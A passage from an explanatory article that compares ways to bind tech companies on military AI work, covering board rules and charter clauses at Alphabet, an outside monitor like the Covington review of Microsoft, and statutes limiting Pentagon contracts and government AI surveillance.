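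Alphabet's directors could adopt a rule requiring a board vote on every military contract, but they could repeal it at their next meeting. A clause in the company's charter would be harder to remove because changing it also requires a shareholder vote, although the founders hold most of the votes. DeepMind joined Google in 2014 with promises about military use and an ethics board. Turner describes DeepMind as an experiment in responsible corporate governance that "had finally failed" (Transformer).

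An outside monitor can tell staff whether the company is keeping its word. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and the firm found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report. But the investigators reviewed only Microsoft's business records, not what the Israeli unit had stored, and Microsoft wrote the public summary. A monitor that staff helped choose and that had the right to publish its findings would be more convincing. For classified work, the monitor would also need a security clearance, which the customer grants.

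A statute is the only one of these that also binds rival companies and the customer. It is slow to win, and Congress can repeal it. But Google's agreement with the Pentagon, and similar agreements with other suppliers, allow any lawful use, so a new law could narrow what they permit without anyone having to renegotiate them. For example, legal experts told Nolan that American law currently lets the government buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. If Congress banned that practice, those agreements would no longer allow it.
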